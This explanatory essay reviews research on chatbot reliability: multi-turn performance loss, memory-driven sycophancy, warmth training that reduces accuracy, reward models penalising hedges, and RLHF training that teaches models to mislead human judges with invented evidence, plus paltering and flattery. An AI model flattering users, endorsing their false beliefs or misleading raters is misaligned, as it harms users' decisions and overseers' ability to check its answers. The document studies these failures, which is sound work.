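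In one of the problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a chatbot that answers before then will say three hours and have to abandon that answer.

All 15 models in the study did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, by an average of 39%. To check whether the rewording was responsible, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. Scores then averaged 95% of those for the original instruction. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested, are typical:

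| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and found that the models mainly became less reliable. Their scores in the best runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Someone who tries a long conversation once may therefore conclude that the chatbot handles it well, while someone else may have the same conversation and not get a useful answer.

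The models often offered a full solution before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers in later turns. They also gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation. Longer responses contained more assumptions. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, wrote responses a third longer than the other models did and performed no better.

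These habits seem to come from raters' preference for long, direct and complete answers. However, the study covers only finished models, so it can't show whether preference tuning caused them. InstructGPT's score on QuAC, which tests answering a series of linked questions, fell after preference tuning, but this is also only weak evidence that the tuning causes such habits.

Repeating the information helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave one piece of information per turn, 65.3 when each new message also repeated everything the user had said so far, and 76.6 when the user restated everything in one last message. It scored 93.0 when it received the original instruction at the start. A user whose conversation has gone wrong is probably better off starting a new one with everything in the first message than continuing to correct the old one.

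Real users rarely reveal one small fact at a time, so the test may exaggerate the problem. But GPT-4o and its smaller version still became much less reliable when Laban and colleagues split some instructions into only two pieces. They think their figures are probably underestimates, because their simulated users never changed the subject and always supplied everything the chatbot needed.

### Newer models

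Some newer models lose much less. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the experiment with ten models and 750 questions that require combining several facts. In most of their tests, the system searched a collection of documents before each answer. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer, and counted only the best attempt in each conversation, which favoured conversations with more turns.

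Even so, spreading a question over several turns lowered scores by an average of 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. When the system used all the messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest of the ten models but still lost 5.4 points. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, although its answers varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

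In the new study's tests without a document search, the average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0 when the clues were spread over several turns. It fell by 2.5 points even when all the clues were in a single message, so spreading them out accounted for only 1.5 points. Rewording had mattered much less in Laban and colleagues' tests. Some of what looks like a failure to keep track of a conversation may therefore be difficulty with the indirect way people talk, as when a user refers to someone as whoever voices a certain cartoon character.

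The documents a system finds also matter, but they explain only part of the gap between single questions and conversations. When Handa and Azad looked only at cases where the single question and the conversation had both turned up every document needed for the answer, the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower.

Chatbots show a similar decline in real conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests them on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on the second follow-up, while the older GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. A version of Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up. These figures are less conclusive than the simulations, because a patient's follow-up may be harder than the first question. Still, they suggest that a good first answer to a medical question is not enough reason to trust a chatbot's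 later answers.

### Scoring context separately

A rater's overall choice reflects everything about an answer, including its use of context, so developers who want to know whether a chatbot notices missing information have to score that separately. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots on health conversations, does this. It groups the conversations into seven themes by kind of situation and scores the answers on several axes, including context-awareness.

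*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the themes of the HealthBench test, which it applies to a medical assistant. One theme, context-seeking, covers whether the model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. Two others cover how well the model adapts to the user, including whether its advice fits the resources, customs and diseases where the user lives and whether its language suits a layperson or a health professional.

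With separate scores, the answer "Yes, at the dose on the packet" might do well on accuracy and badly on context. A ranking would not show that difference. Separate scores also let a developer see whether a new model has improved at medicine or only at asking questions.

Someone still has to decide which missing details matter. For a question about ibuprofen, a list written in advance might include other medicines and pregnancy but omit kidney problems. The people who design the test have to guess instead of the raters comparing answers, but they can take their time and consult doctors. A chatbot could also score well by questioning everyone about everything, unless the test penalises needless questions. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving ties to the direct answer.

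### When the chatbot has a record of the user

A chatbot with a stored note about warfarin wouldn't need to ask. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can save details from one conversation for use in later ones. These memories make answers more relevant, but in several studies they also made chatbots more likely to agree with the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks as they normally would. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. In some runs they replaced the full conversations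 with a memory profile, a summary of what the conversations revealed about the student.

The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without any context, and the change in percentage points when the model had context:

| Model | Without context | With the user's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
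| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user without reservation in about three-quarters of the cases where Reddit users had blamed that person. Neither kind of context significantly affected GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models. Giving a model more information about the user therefore doesn't necessarily make it agree more, though GPT 5.1 was already sycophantic in 41% of its answers without context.

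Information about the user may also be only part of the cause. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have had more influence than the information itself. They also tried long conversations on unrelated topics with no details about the user, and sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. So for some models, almost any long context makes agreement more likely. The Llama figures are the least reliable, since 38% of the students' conversations made the model produce nonsense and had to be excluded.

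In a second test, two of the models explained political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations between a quarter and half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale. It is less clear that this is a fault than it was with the personal conflicts. Readers may find an explanation easier to follow when it uses terms they already accept, but if they always get such explanations, they will seldom meet the other side's best arguments.

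How a chatbot stores information also seems to matter. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), users expressed a misconception in a chat, and the models later had to answer a question about it. Models with a memory system agreed with the misconception more than models that were given the earlier chat itself. The step that extracts memories from the chat caused much of the increase, possibly because it keeps the user's belief but drops the rest of the discussion. For example, a chat in which the user called ibuprofen harmless and the chatbot disagreed could be reduced to a note that the user considers ibuprofen harmless.

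A memory can also be accurate when the chatbot stores it but misleading later. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with what the user has just said from relying on an old memory when the task calls for evidence or newer information. For example, if a user took ibuprofen for years without trouble but started taking warfarin last week, a chatbot that relies on its old note about ibuprofen could give a dangerous answer, even though the user hasn't expressed any opinion for it to agree with.

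### How often stored memories mislead

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief or trait might sway an answer that should not depend on it. The median model failed in nearly 98% of them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%, compared with 87.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers used a program to search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also let each model answer three times and counted the case as a failure if any answer failed. If GPT-5.2's failures were spread evenly over the cases, a 59% rate would mean that about 26% of its individual answers failed, since $1-(1-0.26)^3$ is about 0.59. If it tended to fail repeatedly on the same cases, the share of failed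 answers would be higher. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories caused many of them.

The same models often brought up memories that were irrelevant to the question. The median failure rate for this was 53%, and GPT-5.2 again did best, at 4%. Details about a user's education were especially likely to appear in answers about health.

Some of GPT-5.2's success might come from using memories less. On 100 further questions that required a memory, it failed to use the memory properly in 23% of cases, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. But across all 18 models, skill at using relevant memories was only weakly related to skill at avoiding either kind of misuse, so developers may be able to improve one without ruining the other.

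Long conversations can have a similar effect without any stored profile. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks chatbots' replies for undesirable behaviour, including a flattering tone, at the start of a conversation and as it continues. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth on opening messages to 11th in continuing conversations, and Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th, largely because they flattered users and imitated human speech much more often as conversations continued. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth. GPT-6 Astra came second in continuing conversations, failing 24% of the checks.

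One remedy for misleading memories is to show the chatbot only the relevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that admits only memories close enough in meaning to the user's message. At its strictest setting, average failures from sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. At that setting, the chatbot answering the question about ibuprofen would probably never have seen a note that the user takes warfarin. Having another language model choose the memories led to fewer failures to use helpful ones, but hardly reduced sycophancy. Instructing the chatbot to judge each memory's relevance and not to treat the user's opinions as facts worked better than instructing it to ignore memories by default.

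## Where pleasing answers cost accuracy

A chatbot can sacrifice accuracy to please a user even when it has no stored information about them. For example, a user might write that they've had an awful week, have a terrible headache, and think ibuprofen will be fine with their warfarin. A chatbot trained to be friendly might comfort them without correcting the mistake, while one trained to sound authoritative might call the combination safe so confidently that they see no reason to check.

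Experiments on both problems support different kinds of conclusion. An experiment shows a trade-off if one change in training makes a model both more pleasing and less accurate. It shows only a risk if it finds that raters or reward models favour wording that can hide mistakes, because a chatbot trained on their judgements may not make more mistakes.

### Training models to be warmer

The most direct test of warmth is in a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They picked 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had donated, balancing them across types of request such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 answers in these conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep each answer's exact meaning and factual accuracy.

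The researchers trained five finished assistants, GPT-4o itself and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to imitate the rewritten answers. The models' warmth, on the measure that compares how friends and strangers talk, rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

Both versions answered questions from four test sets in their own words. The researchers took 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). The fourth set has 125 questions that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. To make the medical questions sound like a user's, they changed openings such as "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of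 its marking.

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. In the warm versions, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the estimated average increase was 7.43 points.

The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user mentioned a feeling, described their relationship with the chatbot, or explained how much depended on the answer. In other runs, the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made than the originals in each case:

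| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much depended on the answer | 7.42 |
| Their relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference, so emotion in general is a poor explanation. The experiment didn't test why sadness mattered, but the warm models may have learned to comfort people who seemed to need it, and a correction fits badly into a comforting answer.

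The false beliefs reduced the original models' accuracy, and reduced the warm versions' accuracy more. Every model answered each question with and without the false belief, so an increase in errors reflects answers that changed when the user stated it. Warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse the user's mistake.

### The abstract's larger figures

The abstract of the *Nature* paper reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the paper never explains how this range relates to its average of 7.43 points. The range can't describe a typical plain question, since the increase was below 10 points on all four test sets.

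The statistical model helps to show where larger increases could come from. It estimates the effect of warmth on the odds of an error, which are the number of wrong answers for each right one:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{warm}} = e^{0.4266}\times\text{odds}_{\text{original}} \approx 1.53\times\text{odds}_{\text{original}}$$

If the original model is wrong 4% of the time, multiplying its odds of error by 1.53 gives an error rate of 6%. If it is wrong 35% of the time, the new rate is 45%. The same effect therefore adds 2 percentage points on an easy task and 10 on a hard one. The increase is largest, at about 11 points, when the original model is wrong a little less than half the time.

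Increases of 20 or 30 points must therefore come from particular models in particular conditions, where warmth reduced accuracy much more than average. The paper's charts of losses in each context fit this reading, since the scale ends at about 6 points for GPT-4o but goes to 25 for Qwen-32b, one of the open models. Better figures for a typical effect are 7.43 points for a plain question and 11 or 12 points for a message that contains sadness or a false belief.

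### Ruling out other explanations

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the further training had damaged the models in ways unrelated to warmth. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and on school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Most of them had apparently kept their general abilities but used them less reliably in conversation.

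The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But each 100 characters made a difference of only 0.32 points, so the 143-character gap accounts for less than half a point. The increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

Training on rewritten conversations does not, by itself, make a model less accurate. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These cold versions made anywhere from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm versions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

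In the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), only two models had cold versions, and the difference was significant in about 90% of comparisons. A later version added GPT-4o, which made the result broader but somewhat less uniform. The title also changed from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy", which suits the evidence better.

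GPT-4o may have softened corrections or dropped warnings when it rewrote answers to be warmer, despite its instructions, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If this happened often, the models were trained on examples that were less accurate as well as warmer. The cold versions don't rule this out, because GPT-4o would be less likely to soften an answer when asked to be direct.

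Another experiment partly addresses this doubt. The researchers used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm, without any further training and so without rewritten examples. Accuracy still tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user had stated a false belief.

The study shows that making these models warmer can also make them less accurate. But the models learned warmth by imitation, without anyone choosing between two answers, so the study leaves open whether raters' choices produce that warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, but they did not test this, and some raters prefer a neutral tone.

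The five models also date from 2024. Developers may now train assistants in ways that protect accuracy better, and users may rarely combine a sad remark, a false belief and a factual question in one message. But companies that build companion apps may train on far more intimate conversations than these, using much the same method.

### Errors that raters miss

Confident answers could reduce accuracy by persuading raters, who won't penalise mistakes in an answer they believe. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of raters check 900 texts, mostly written by chatbots, for ten kinds of error, and a separate group score the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

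The researchers then varied how sure the chatbots sounded. They instructed five models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Raters saw the answers but not these instructions. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves, to estimate how many factual errors there really were:

| Instruction to the chatbot | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
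|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported about half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and about a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. They thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate of the three kinds, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The raters' instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so presumably many didn't, or stopped once an answer seemed right.

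The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Caution also raised refusals from 3.5% of answers to 24%. Still, for missed errors to explain why the first column falls while the second rises, raters would have to be missing them at very different rates.

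Answers that raters found more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may mean that raters liked assertiveness, or that good answers tend to sound assured. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a Cohere model to look for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 sounded more assertive when raters gave the two models' answers similar scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides RLHF.

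The experiment therefore shows that training a chatbot on such ratings risks making it less accurate. Whether it does depends on what else the reward model has learned.

### Calibration and hedging

Authoritative wording would do little harm if chatbots were well calibrated and used it only when they were likely to be right. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

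OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described the base model as well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. The report found that later training made the calibration worse. That training included imitation as well as RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

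The objective used in RLHF suggests how preferences could contribute to overconfidence. For example, the starting model might give answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these probabilities might accurately reflect the uncertainty. If the reward model scores A half a point higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by $e^5$, or about 148. The probability of A rises to 99.6%, although A is no more likely to be true.

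Confidence can also refer to a chatbot's wording, such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure, but". Users see this wording but rarely see the probabilities. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied such wording in nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. They asked the models 284 exam questions in many ways and sorted the expressions of confidence in the answers.

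When the prompt contained only the question, the models hardly ever indicated how sure they were. When asked to show their reasoning or their confidence, they expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. Answers marked as certain were right more often than those marked as doubtful (53% compared with 32%, where guessing would have scored 25%), but nearly half of the answers marked as certain were still wrong.

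Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find where the habit of sounding certain began. The base model and the version trained by imitation expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. OpenAI may have changed other things between versions, but the timing suggests that RLHF caused the shift.

### Raters' dislike of doubt

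In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters chose texts that expressed certainty slightly less often than plain texts, which doesn't support the obvious explanation that raters like certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

The effect was far stronger in a reward model trained on these datasets. For short replies to questions about capital cities, the model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges means a predicted 99.7% chance that raters will choose the plain statement. The effect was stronger partly because a hedge makes up much of a short reply, whereas the datasets' longer texts differed in many other ways. Even so, training a chatbot against that reward model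 would strongly discourage it from expressing doubt.

This reward model is now old, but the problem has outlasted it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same model with four newer ones, including the leader of a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right and wrong answers and compared the scores. A reward model that knows the subject should rank the four kinds of answer like this:

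$$r(\text{right})\ \ge\ r(\text{right, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, even though a hedge should improve a wrong answer by warning the user. Hedging a right answer makes it less useful, because the user then doubts a fact. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

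The preference turned out to be fairly easy to remove. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, $h$, before calculating the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, $p$, with its length set to 1. They then subtracted the part of each answer's list that lies along that direction:

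$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With this correction, all five models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. The models already had the information needed for sensible scoring, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it. These results cover only the scores, and a chatbot trained on the corrected scores might still hedge in the wrong places.

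Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers that Singhal and colleagues documented, but Fein and colleagues found that several of these models overcorrect and penalise length. On school mathematics problems, the models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a correct one padded to nearly 500 words.

### How users read a chatbot's confidence

Raters' dislike of hedging matters more if users depend on hedges to decide what to check. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Players saw the beginning of a reply from an imaginary AI and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt, and nearly 90% of the time when it simply began "The answer is".

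People treat a plain statement as a confident one, so a chatbot that leaves out its doubts will lead users to trust it even if it never claims to be certain. This helps explain how raters who are indifferent to the words "I'm certain" can still train a chatbot to sound sure of everything.

In a longer version, players saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had made the right decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin's wording always matched his accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

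For another group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and perfectly calibrated after that. These players chose correctly 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. For a third group, Marvin was needlessly doubtful five times. They did worse at first, at 66%, but then reached 98%. Unnecessary hedging hurt users' decisions while it lasted, but a few confident mistakes left users unsure how to read Marvin even after he had become reliable.

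Each group had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth as likely spammers. A game about capitals also has lower stakes than a question about medicines. Still, the pattern suggests that raters undervalue hedges, because they judge one answer at a time and never see how a series of confident mistakes affects a user's later decisions.

### Learning to convince

The studies of raters and reward models leave out the last step, in which a chatbot trains on the rewards and people judge the result. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) included this step in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One of their models answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs.

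For the stories, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded code only for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The programming experiment therefore imitated human checking and did not use a reward model trained on preferences.

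The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers from before and after RLHF. Readers had the story and three minutes for each question, and programmers had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people more likely to believe them:

| Task and reward | Rise in answers people approved (points) | Wrong answers people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
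|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the change. People didn't put in less effort either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran slightly more tests.

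Wen and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other within an answer, which made its mistakes easier to notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs it wrote also became harder to read, so students relied on running their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

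### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results and found that the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. This casts doubt on the apparent finding that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens but were cut to fewer than 500 during training. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

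The reward model scored the argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, without access to the story, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Neither model could determine which answer was right, and persuasiveness was nearly all that training could improve. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

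They then reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

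The original study's first author told the critics that the reward model was not given the story because human judges in earlier research had not had full access to it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information, and that the paper didn't mention the restriction. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

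They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges, so they can't say how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating the original figures as a measure of what standard RLHF does.

After this correction, the human results still show what can happen when the reward can't reflect whether an answer is true. Another comparison in the original study supports this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and people accepted wrong answers far less often. A reward model that has never seen the story is an extreme case, but a rater without medical training who compares two answers about warfarin is in a similar position, so the finding is best read as a warning about questions that raters can't check.

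### Misleading without false statements

Pleasing answers can also be less candid. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. It introduces an index of a model's indifference to truth and describes four forms this indifference takes: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering.

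Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. A shop's chatbot palters if, when asked whether a tent is waterproof, it replies that thousands of campers love the tent's tough fabric. The reply is accurate but not candid, and ordinary tests of factual knowledge would not count it as an error.

The study's tests include 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. It reports that RLHF significantly increased this kind of talk, and that asking a model to reason step by step made empty rhetoric and paltering worse, although developers usually expect such reasoning to improve answers. Because the study compares models before and after RLHF, it is evidence of a trade-off in candour as well as a weakness in raters.

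Applying its categories, though, requires some estimate of the evidence available to the model. "Studies suggest this may help" is a weasel phrase if that evidence indicates that the product is useless, and an honest hedge if the evidence is mixed. A developer who penalised such phrases everywhere would remove some evasions, but also the hedges that Zhou's players found useful.

### When training improves accuracy

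Preference tuning has also made models more truthful. InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA doubled at the preference step. Although OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first, it had also told them to judge truthfulness, and many popular misconceptions are easy to look up. Training for warmth raised errors on the same set of questions by 8.4 points. The models, prompts and scoring all differed, but the contrast is a reason not to equate what raters prefer with warmth.

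The corrected version of the story experiment is stronger evidence in one respect. Its reward came from Chatbot Arena votes and was not designed to measure accuracy, yet accuracy still rose by 23 points. People's general preferences evidently contain a good deal of information about truth, which a reward model can use if it has material to check an answer against.

A change of tone needn't reduce accuracy either. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Instant, the March 2026 model with fewer caveats and less unwanted reassurance, makes fewer false statements than its predecessor. This is weak evidence that warmth doesn't reduce accuracy, since the change wasn't meant to make the model warmer. The cold versions in the *Nature* study likewise lost little accuracy, and some gained. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, and the improvement may have had nothing to do with tone, since a new release combines many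 changes.

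## Why tuned chatbots agree with users and flatter them

A chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false. Suppose someone plans to sell packed lunches to offices for $9 each. The ingredients cost $5 and delivery costs another $5, so they will lose $1 on every lunch. They show the plan to a chatbot, which correctly replies that the menu is varied, the offices are close together and no other firm delivers there. The reply doesn't mention the loss, which should stop them from going ahead.

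The answer is accurate but lacks candour. A candid chatbot need not list every fault. It could leave out a spelling mistake on the second page, because knowing about it wouldn't change what the user does. A chatbot that gives the same reply because it never added up the costs has failed at analysis rather than candour.

To tell these failures apart, researchers have to check what a chatbot gets right when the user hasn't hinted at an answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15 famous poems. They first confirmed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could name each poet. Then they credited each poem to someone else and asked for an analysis, and the assistants often repeated the false credit without correcting it. One assistant could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" but went along with a user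 who attributed it to Sylvia Plath.

### Four kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user, or praising them, against the facts or sound judgement. The lunch plan could prompt several kinds. The chatbot would be agreeing with a false claim if it confirmed the user's statement that $9 covers the costs, and it would be flattering the user if it called the plan brilliant. If the user mentioned paying for the first month out of a joint account without telling their partner, the chatbot would show uncritical moral approval by admiring their courage. If the user asked how to double sales by Christmas, the chatbot might accept a bad framing and supply ten sound marketing ideas, although every extra sale would add to the loss.

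A fact-checker would catch the false claim about costs but find nothing wrong with the marketing ideas. A chatbot can even contradict a user and flatter them at the same time. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who says they think they did something wrong. If the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with what they said but tells them what they hoped to hear.

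Different kinds of tests can therefore put the same model at opposite ends of a ranking. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash flattered users least of the eight models they tested. An earlier study, which measured how often models gave up correct answers under pressure, had ranked it the most sycophantic.

Agreeing with a user is often correct, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts an answer as sycophantic only if it fails to give a correction or qualification that the user's claim needed. The study tested 14 models with messages designed to tempt them into agreeing. The best model agreed inappropriately in 0.2% of cases and the worst in 48%. On average, the models did so in 34% of cases where the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% where the user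 seemed open to it.

### Comparing chatbots with people

Agreement with a false claim is easier to measure than moral approval or acceptance of a bad framing, because researchers can check the claim. For the harder cases, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with people. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, the self-image that politeness also protects.

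In the benchmark, a language model checks whether each answer to a request for advice reassures the user emotionally, whether it avoids direct guidance and whether it accepts the premise of the question. It scores answers written by people in the same way. To test for moral approval, the benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Some posts also have a second version told from the other person's side, and a chatbot that clears the narrator in both versions has sided with whoever was asking.

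In the published version of *ELEPHANT*, 11 models preserved the user's face 45 percentage points more than people did, on average. The preprint, which covered eight models, gives a breakdown for general advice:

| Behaviour | Chatbots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking differently | 53% | 17% |
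| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

Much of this gap may not be sycophancy. People accepted the framing 60% of the time, presumably because most questions have nothing wrong with them. The scoring also counts "strategies that might help" as indirect language, although a user could act on the advice. The human answers came from sources such as online forums, where advice is often blunt. One person's response to a worried partner began "End it", and few people would want a chatbot to answer that way.

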